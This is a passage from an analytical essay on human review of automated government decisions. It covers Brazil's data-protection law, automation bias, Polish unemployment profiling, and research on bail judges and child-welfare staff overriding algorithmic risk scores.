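If Brazil's is one of the twelve policies in which Green found an explicit right to human intervention, the correction only lowers the count to eleven. Green's main argument, that people perform badly as reviewers, does not depend on whether one country requires human review.

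Brazil's government considered requiring human reviewers and decided against it, and its published reasons were about cost. It did not ask whether reviewers would correct more errors than they created, so Green's complaint about unexamined assumptions still applies, even though Brazil rejected human review. Evidence that human reviewers perform poorly is not a criticism of Article 20 itself, because an agency can comply with the article without employing any.

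### What a machine can reconsider

A second decision must be able to differ from the first for a good reason, and one made by software is not necessarily worse than one made by an official.

The software refused the INSS claimant because it had no step for sending unconfirmed farm work to an official. If the claimant asked for a review and the INSS ran the same program on the same records, it would refuse the claim again. In the formula for the error rate after review, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate would both be zero, so the review would leave the error rate unchanged.

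A different program would help only if it did not make the same mistakes as the first. It might, for example, use a newer income record or send every claim with unconfirmed farm work to staff. Two programs that rely on the same wrong entry in a government database will usually make the same error. An official may also rely on that entry, but can at least phone the claimant or read a document that the software can't interpret.

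Brazilian opinion is divided on whether a human must carry out the review. ANPD (2025) summarised the responses to a public consultation on AI and automated decisions. Some respondents argued that automated review can be sufficient if it is effective. Others pointed out that human reviewers also have biases, including too much confidence in the automated result. One respondent argued that the LGPD does not require a human but does require somebody or something to consider the person's arguments. On that view, running the same program again would not count as a review. This seems the best reading of Article 20, because otherwise a person who requested a review might only get the same answer again.

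### From a refusal to a remedy

Review on request can correct a mistake only if the person affected receives the decision, learns that a machine made it, asks for a review, gets a better decision, and then receives what the agency owes them.

The LGPD helps little with the first two steps. Public bodies must publish clear information about how they use personal data, preferably on their websites, and people can find out on what terms an organisation processes their data. That information must include their rights, "with explicit mention" of the ones in Article 18, such as access and correction. The right to a review is in Article 20, so organisations do not have to mention it explicitly. The law also does not expressly require organisations to state in a refusal letter that software made the decision. Respondents to the ANPD consultation disagreed about whether the LGPD obliges organisations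 to tell people they are using AI.

Article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, so a claimant who assumes that an official read the file has no reason to invoke it. Information about the criteria and procedures would reveal the software's role, but the agency has to provide it only on request. A claimant can also make an ordinary request for access to personal data. Under the LGPD, an organisation must normally reply within 15 days with a full statement of where the data came from, what criteria it used and for what purpose, again subject to trade secrets. Other laws can set different deadlines for public bodies. A claimant who sees an outdated salary in the reply can demand its correction under Article 18, which may be more useful than a review.

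Requesting a review also takes time, confidence and often an internet connection. Respondents to the consultation agreed that organisations should offer simple channels for requests, and some wanted these to work for people with disabilities or little experience of computers. One response, however, would have required people to prove their identity, that the decision was solely automated, and that it had affected their interests. Claimants would struggle to prove that a decision was solely automated, because only the agency knows what happened inside its system.

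A machine or a person may then reconsider the decision. If the refusal stands, the claimant can complain to the ANPD or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. The ANPD cannot fine a public body that breaks the law, but it can warn the body, publicise the violation and order data blocked or deleted. If it has already imposed a lesser penalty in the same case, it can also suspend or prohibit the processing. Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that applied these penalties to public bodies, but Congress restored it in 2019. The penalties do not themselves reverse a refusal. A court can order compensation for harm caused by unlawful data processing. It may also reverse the burden of proof if the allegation is plausible, if the person lacks the means to produce evidence, or if producing it would be too onerous. That could help a claimant a good deal, since the agency would then have to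 show what its software did. But a lawsuit is slow for someone who needs money for rent, and Article 20 does not require the agency to pay while the dispute continues.

Losses at each step compound, as the table shows for 1,000 people whom software has wrongly refused. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe the INSS or any other agency.

| Step | Share who get through it | People left out of 1,000 |
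|---|---|---|
| Receives and reads the refusal | 90% | 900 |
| Learns that software decided and that a review is possible | 50% | 450 |
| Asks for a review | 40% | 180 |
| Gets a correct decision from the review | 70% | 126 |
| Receives the money in time for it to help | 90% | 113 |

Only about one in nine of these people gets a timely remedy, although no single step looks disastrous. Even if reviewers corrected every mistake brought to them, the number who get one would rise only from 113 to 162. If the agency instead told everyone who read the refusal that software had decided and that they could ask for a review, the number would double to about 227. This assumes that the newly informed people would be as likely to ask as the others, but they might not be, because those who find out for themselves are probably more determined.

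The success rate of reviews can also be misleading. Suppose that 120 people whom the software rightly refused also ask for a review, and reviewers wrongly grant 12 of those claims. The agency would then have reversed 138 of 300 contested decisions, or 46%. This rate doesn't show whether the safeguard works or how accurate the software is, because it covers only people who asked for a review, and 874 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals still stand. To find such errors, the agency would have to check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

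Brazil's federal audit court examined the INSS's automatic refusals and found errors in 10.94% of those from early 2024. If the same rate had applied to the 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025, about 30,700 of them would have contained errors. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the INSS may have changed its software in between, but the estimate gives an idea of how many people would have to request a review before the errors could be corrected.

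An agency could avoid most of these losses by reviewing refusals without waiting for requests. It could send every automatic refusal above a certain value to an official, or recheck past refusals once it discovers a fault such as the missing farm-work step. The INSS could identify the claimants from its own records, even if they did not know that a program had refused them.

### The rule the ANPD has yet to write

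The ANPD considers that the law obliges it to regulate Article 20, and put AI on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. It began with a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which asked fifteen questions, several about automated decisions. In May 2025 it published the technical note, which sorts the 124 responses into points of agreement and disagreement and does not state the authority's own position. Tiago Neves Furtado, a Brazilian lawyer, commented at the time that the right to a review was already in force but its application to real AI systems "remains unclear" (Furtado, in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*).

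Respondents broadly agreed that a decision is solely automated unless a human plays a significant part in it. An official who merely endorses the algorithm's result to avoid Article 20 would not meet that standard. If the ANPD adopted this view, it would narrow the loophole much as the European regulators' guidelines did.

The responses disagreed about whether Article 20 should cover scores and other intermediate results. Two argued that it should cover an automated step that influences a later decision, while others said that such a step doesn't affect anyone by itself. The EU's Court of Justice answered a similar question in SCHUFA. At the INSS, Brazil's answer would determine whether a claimant could contest a fraud flag before an official acted on it.

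Respondents disagreed most sharply over human review. Many thought it necessary when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, or when there are signs of discrimination. Opponents cited the cost and the difficulty of adapting businesses designed to run without staff. Some also argued that the legislature had deliberately left human review out, and one warned the ANPD against creating a parallel requirement with no basis in the law.

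That objection is strong against a rule requiring a human in every review. Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that would have told the ANPD to regulate human review, and Congress did not insist on such a requirement when it had the chance. The objection would be weaker if the ANPD instead specified what a review must achieve. It could require an organisation to consider the person's arguments and any new documents, give reasons for the result, and reply by a fixed date. Some software might meet that standard for simple claims. For the rest, an agency would have to use staff, even though the rule did not mention them. The ANPD could also encourage human review without requiring it, for example by treating it as a mitigating circumstance when it finds a violation, as some respondents suggested.

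The consultation is a weak basis for rules about government. Seventy of the 124 respondents answered on behalf of an organisation that processes data, and only 3%, or about four, were public institutions. Many of the examples concern credit and hiring. Agreement among these respondents shows little about what a benefit agency could manage or what its claimants need.

### The AI bill and the 2026 elections

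Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. The main proposal is bill PL 2338/2023, a general framework for AI that the Senate has passed. Some respondents to the ANPD's consultation pointed to the bill's provisions on transparency and users' rights, and urged the authority to wait for Congress before adding its own obligations.

The long wait for AI regulation continued in June 2026, when Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, postponed a vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta did so because the Chamber was still working on its text and wanted an understanding with the Senate first. The unfinished text was a report by the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Agreement mattered because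 a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)). On 1 October, a few days before the elections, the Chamber was still discussing the bill with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)). If the ANPD had followed the advice to wait, it would still have been waiting more than twenty months after its consultation closed.

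In June 2026 a congressional committee on science and technology approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Committee approval does not make it law, and a right for consumers might not help someone whom the INSS has refused a pension, because a person claiming a public benefit isn't obviously a consumer. PL 846/2026, another bill before Congress, would create a law on AI governance in the public sector, where the 2019 veto left benefit claimants without a guaranteed human reviewer.

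## When officials accept wrong recommendations

Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. The usual explanation for reviewers' failures is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or to overlook problems it doesn't flag, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green cites numerous studies that found this bias, including among experts. But professionals also ignore good advice from software, and some officials accept wrong recommendations for reasons unrelated to trust in machines.

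### How errors get past a reviewer

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of mistake. One is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contradicting evidence. The official in the housing benefit example made this error by trusting last year's tax record even after reading the dismissal letter. Police in Detroit also made this error when they arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that Green describes as clearly incorrect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States.

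An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A benefits officer might pay a claim supported by an obviously altered payslip because the fraud software did not flag it. An agency that audits only the cases its software flagged will miss these errors.

Both kinds of mistake require the official to have evidence against the software's recommendation. Officials often have none, because they rely on the same wrong record as the software.

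Time also limits how many errors an official can catch. An official with 40 claims to review in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, the official can check 16 claims and must sign the other 24 unread. Even if they never miss an error in a claim they check, they will catch only about 40% of the errors unless they can guess which claims are most likely to be wrong.

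Officials also have to consider how their decisions could affect them personally. Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into groups, and staff had to justify their choice of group only if it differed from the software's.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *q* that a recommendation is wrong. Rejecting a correct recommendation would bring the official an amount of blame *B*, and accepting a wrong one would bring *b*. An official who wants only to avoid blame will override the software when

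***q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *B***

which is the same as *q* > *B* / (*B* + *b*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, the official overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the official has to be more than 80% sure. If nobody ever blames officials for agreeing, they will never override, however obvious the error. Having to write a justification raises the threshold further.

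This exaggerates, since most officials care about more than blame, but it shows how someone could knowingly approve a recommendation that is probably wrong. Warning such an official about automation bias would not help, because the official already doubts the software. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper on oversight covers this problem when it lists as a false assumption that operators will have "fitting intentions".

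### Why checking can be harder than deciding

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to specify and leave the operator with the parts that were too difficult to automate, as well as the task of monitoring the machine. The operator's skills also deteriorate because they no longer practise the ordinary work. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but Green applies the argument to officials who oversee algorithms.

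To check a software recommendation properly, a benefits officer has to read the documents, work out what happened and apply the rules, just as if they were deciding the claim from scratch. If their result differs from the software's, they also have to find out why. Asking only whether the recommendation looks plausible is quicker, but it won't catch a refusal based on an outdated salary, because that refusal looks the same as one based on a current salary.

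Officers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, an officer who reviews 50 claims a day will encounter about one error a day. At 0.2%, that falls to about one every two weeks. After hundreds of correct results in a row, the officer can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, and so may pay less attention.

The comparison with industrial plants is limited because a plant operator may have seconds to react to a fault, while a benefits officer can usually put a difficult file aside until the next day. The comparison applies better to the loss of skill. New staff who have only approved recommendations may never learn to recognize an unusual claim, and the experienced colleagues who could have taught them will eventually retire.

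### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. To simulate job performance, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment tripled, and chose how much to give back.

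The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned money based on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Those advised by a model saw its grades for each applicant, and the researchers told them plainly that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

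| Group | Professionals | Choices between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women |
| Fair AI | 474 | No gender bias |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

The professionals did not seem to trust the model blindly. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take advice from software, and say they did not observe automation bias.

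Advice that people mostly ignored could reverse the direction of discrimination because a small influence adds up if it always favours the same sex. Suppose that professionals deciding alone would choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. If a model changes only 50 of those choices, all in favour of men, the number falls to 470. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that reviewers are protecting anyone.

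The experiment is less informative about factual mistakes. The generic models were better predictors, with about 91% to 92% accuracy against 84.5% for the fair ones, though the researchers warn that these figures may be too high because they had no separate test data. A professional who followed the generic model was often acting on a correct prediction that used someone's gender. A catch rate that counted only false predictions would not include these cases.

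The researchers also deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same facts. An official who has met the applicant might do better. The stakes were small too. The human resources staff earned about 6 euros on average and the bankers 4.40 euros, and none of their choices affected a real job or loan.

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The JRC's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that overseers often go along with an AI's biases when these suit the organisation's norms and objectives.

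Thirteen volunteers are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim is plausible and would matter a great deal in a benefit agency. If managers are under pressure to cut spending, the agency has more reason to worry about wrongful payments than about wrongful refusals, which mostly harm the claimant. Reviewers who take their employer's side would probably look harder for wrongful payments.

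### Errors that match what officials already believe

People also follow bad advice from other people. To show that there is something special about automation, an experiment has to compare the two.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, and a second experiment gave the same result.

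The participants may still have followed wrong advice from the algorithm and the expert equally often. If so, an agency would have a problem with its reviewers, and this result suggests that replacing its software with a human adviser would not fix it.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

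The researchers later ran a third experiment with Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggested that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the experiment could not test it, so the evidence is mixed on whether officials adhere selectively on ethnic lines.

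In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. The researchers concluded that officers may correct a faulty recommendation, but that a fair system cannot be relied on to correct an officer's prejudice.

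Some of this agreement would happen even if officials ignored the software. An officer who already plans to patrol the station will go there whether or not the software recommends it. To measure the software's effect, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. The JRC experiment included a group without AI, in which the professionals' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about as much as in the groups with AI.

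If officials accept some errors more readily than others, an overall catch rate can hide the difference. Suppose fraud software wrongly flags 100 people from a country's majority and 100 from a minority that officials distrust. If reviewers clear 60 of the first group and 30 of the second, their overall catch rate is 45%. An agency that looked only at this figure would not notice that 70 innocent people in the minority remained under suspicion, compared with 40 in the majority.

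### When an accurate score changes the decision

A score can distort a decision even if it is accurate. A judge deciding on pretrial release has to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court and then decide how much that risk matters. Risk scores are supposed to help with the estimate, but Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen found in a 2021 experiment that the scores also change how much weight people give to risk.

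A judge might guess that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court but release him so that he can look after his children. With a risk score, the judge would learn that the chance is really 30%. That estimate is more accurate and more favourable to the defendant, but if seeing the score makes risk seem like the main question, the judge might detain him.

Records of overrides would not reveal this, because the judge accepted a correct score. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public making simulated decisions, and experienced judges may have firmer views about how much risk to tolerate. Still, the harm Green and Chen found would remain even if reviewers caught every wrong prediction.

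### Facial recognition in London

Police in London tested live facial recognition, which compares faces in a public place with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. Researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the system. According to Green's account of their work, officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

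This is some of the clearest evidence that officials in the field trust software too much, because it compares what they believed with how often the system was right. But the officers may still have been useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 matches were correct and officers believed 60 of the 100. At least 40 of those 60 would have been wrong, and each could have led police to stop an innocent person. The officers would also have rejected 40 matches, and if all 40 were false, they would have caught half of the system's 80 errors.

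An agency would be alarmed if it compared these officers with perfect reviewers, but pleased if it compared them with a policy of acting on every match. Neither comparison is enough to decide whether the police should use a system that is wrong four times out of five.

### Unemployment profiles in Poland

Poland's job centres provide a rare nationwide record of how often officials overrode an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, software assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third, who often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, could in practice get very little.

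The software used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from the person's registration, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed answers. Each answer was worth up to eight points. The software combined the points into two scores, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to work. It then used fixed cut-offs to recommend a profile, and the caseworker made the final choice.

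Caseworkers almost always agreed with the software. Early statistics cited in Jędrzej Niklas's article *Poland*, published by AlgorithmWatch, show that they overrode it in just under 1% of cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later put the rate below 4%. Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider each decision in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

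Such a low override rate would not be a failure if the algorithm were nearly always right, but there are good reasons to think it was not. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) showed that the algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people was unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical tool psychologists use to measure traits. They had also fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses.

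One of those assumptions was about how many people should be in each profile. The labour ministry wanted 60% in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, partly for economic reasons. It later quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands of people.

Their circumstances had not changed, only the formula. The law required a profile to suit a person's needs, so if only one profile suited each of these people, either the old formula or the new one was wrong about them. Between them, the two formulas must therefore have been wrong about at least 10% of unemployed people, which means that at least one was wrong about 5% or more. If staff overrode fewer than 4% of recommendations under both formulas, they can't have corrected all of these errors through overrides, even if every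 override was right. (Someone near a cut-off might have done equally well in either profile, which would make the true number of errors smaller.)

The official rate also misses cases where caseworkers chose their answers so that the software would recommend the profile they wanted. The system would record these cases as agreement, and the caseworkers would not have to justify anything. In some job centres staff effectively let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. A national average combines offices where nobody questioned the software with offices where staff had learned to work around it.

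*How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish caseworkers oversaw the profiling, argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations that make people rely on software. It identifies four other influences: public policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. The record supports this view, because the shortage of time came from how the job centres were run, and the software made it easier to agree than to disagree.

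Caseworkers went along with the profiles even though many of them doubted the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. Staff had the legal power to move them out of it.

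## Whether officials' overrides correct errors

American judges often override their software's recommendations, unlike Polish caseworkers, who rarely did so. Most of the evidence from courts suggests that these overrides do more harm than good. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, however, staff resisted faulty scores and kept the algorithm from widening a racial gap.

### How a study can tell a good override from a bad one

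When an official overrides an algorithm to release a defendant, researchers can check the decision against what he did next, but if the override jailed him, they can't observe what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since officials' decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records. Child welfare agencies face the same problem because they remove a child from home only after an investigation. A report that staff dismiss therefore can't lead to a removal, however dangerous the home is.

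The simplest remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, explain why this is risky. A judge may have detained someone because of a fact the score leaves out, and that fact may have made the person more dangerous than others with the same score.

Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who do worse than an algorithm can be estimated only within a very wide range. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share who did worse than the algorithm was anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have missed court or been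 arrested again.

The researchers got a more useful answer from the court's near-random assignment of cases among judges working the same shifts. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' records to see what happens when people whom a strict judge would have detained go free. No judge releases everyone, so they had to extrapolate from the most lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

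A judge might also override a score without disagreeing about the risk, because she wants to detain fewer people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest scores. If more of the judge's 80 missed court or were arrested again, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to release.

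### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Across 37,855 cases, the judges in this city overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimated that nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

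This is the strongest evidence against overrides. The city's law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which excludes other legitimate reasons judges often have for departing from a risk score. The researchers also found similar results when they looked separately at missed hearings, new arrests and arrests for violence.

Experiments have had similar results. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would offend, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw it made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They must therefore have created more errors than they corrected when they departed from its predictions. Green adds that participants showed racial bias in how they used the algorithm's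 predictions.

Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced a risk score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated that always following the score would have shortened sentences and reduced the number of people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Because they assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the estimate as tentative.

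Stevenson and Doleac's evidence on who benefited from overrides doesn't depend on that assumption. Judges' departures from the score were related to an offender's age, marital status and job, all of which were associated with more lenient sentences. They were also related to race, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. A judge could defend leniency towards someone with a steady job, but no aim of sentencing justifies treating Black offenders more harshly.

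In Kentucky, the racial gap in pretrial detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises two explanations from a 2019 study by Alex Albright. Judges in whiter counties followed lenient recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. These overrides would have made the outcome less fair even if the score had been perfectly fair.

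In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright later found that a recommendation can influence judges even when they already know the risk score. Kentucky began adding recommendations to cases with scores below a cut-off in June 2011, when judges had already been seeing the scores for some time, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Albright found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper suggested that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes, because they could point out that the state had advised release if a released defendant committed a crime.

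Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so although these judges overrode the algorithm less, they had apparently not become better at spotting its mistakes.

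### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and scores the report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

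The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated certain scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault as a natural test of human oversight. They compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have produced, and checked whether staff had treated the wrong scores differently.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could do this without knowing about the fault because they could listen to the caller and look up the family's records themselves.

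The test also avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers could compare the wrong score with the corrected one without knowing what happened to children whose reports staff dismissed. But a corrected score can still be a bad prediction. The study therefore shows that staff resisted errors caused by bad data, but not that they could tell which children were in danger.

Staff's decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it when they departed from many of its wrong scores. The errors were often mild, though, and most scores were right or nearly right, so the study provides little evidence of how staff would cope with a tool that was badly wrong most of the time.

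Other research has found that people catch some errors and miss others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### Staff who narrowed a racial gap

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny County's staff with those the tool would have made alone, assuming the county would have investigated every child with a high score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with a corrected dataset that the county sent them later. The table shows both sets of results.

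| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated by the tool alone: Black / white children | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Investigated by staff using the tool: Black / white children | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff using the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

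In the corrected data, staff cut the racial gap by 10.8 points. This doesn't seem to be mainly because they investigated fewer children overall than the tool would have, though that alone could narrow the gap. The tool's "mandatory" label covered only 26.4% of children, far fewer than staff investigated, and still had a gap of 11.7 points.

Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. With the tool, the gap was 7.1 points. Staff prevented a biased tool from making the gap much wider, but the disparity remained nearly the same as before. An agency that cited these results to support a tool with human oversight would still have to explain why it needed the tool.

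A score can also correct errors by staff. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff had reduced a disparity that the tool would have caused.

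### What the oversight formula shows about Allegheny County

The accuracy figures allow a partial test with the formula for the error rate after review. In the corrected data, the tool alone would have been wrong about 51.6% of children, while staff using it were wrong about 49.6%. Review therefore lowered the error rate by 2 percentage points. Stapleton and colleagues do not report the catch rate *c* or the wrongful override rate *w*, but the two must satisfy:

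**0.516*c* − 0.484*w* = 0.020**

For example, if staff overrode 30% of the tool's correct outputs, they must have corrected about 32% of its wrong ones. Among 1,000 children, they would have corrected 165 errors and created 145.

The staff's advantage over the tool is very small. Staff were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from a coin toss, and the tool was right less often than that. In the original data, staff did 4.5 percentage points worse than the tool, so which did better depends on how the county cleaned its records.

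Accuracy was measured by whether the outcomes that the tool tries to predict later happened. But staff had to decide whether a report deserved investigation, which isn't the same as predicting a child's removal from home, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the staff were guessing. Stapleton and colleagues compare using this measure to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing", and don't conclude whether staff or the tool were more accurate. Their finding that staff reduced the tool's racial gap is firmer, because it held in both datasets.

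### Information that the score leaves out

Allegheny County's staff could catch errors because they had evidence that the tool lacked. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that staff could see the correct information in the county's systems when the tool's inputs were wrong. A caller might also describe an injury that was not yet recorded in any database. The professionals in the JRC's hiring and lending experiment had no such extra evidence.

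Extra information doesn't help every judge. All the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study received details that the algorithm ignored, such as a defendant's address and a fuller description of the charges. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant, but the less skilled judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff that a defendant might be dangerous. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

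In a survey, the less skilled judges said demographic factors such as race mattered far more to them when setting bail, while the skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford to pay. The skilled judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The researchers could estimate what share of judges were skilled, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the skilled ones, because each judge handled a limited number of cases and chance had a large effect on the results. It would therefore be hard to let only skilled judges override the algorithm. Training all judges to focus on the more useful information seems more practical, but the researchers did not test whether it works.

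Whether officials can correct an error also depends on the kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between tasks whose answer could in principle be discovered now, such as diagnosing an illness, and predictions of what people will do. A wrong entry in a family's record is like a diagnosis, because staff can check it against the original record. When a score gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing court, a judge has no document to check whether he will. Benefit decisions are often closer to the first kind of task. An official who reads a dismissal letter can establish that last year's salary is out of date, so the poor results from bail courts may understate how well officials in welfare agencies can correct errors.

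### The randomised trial in Dane County

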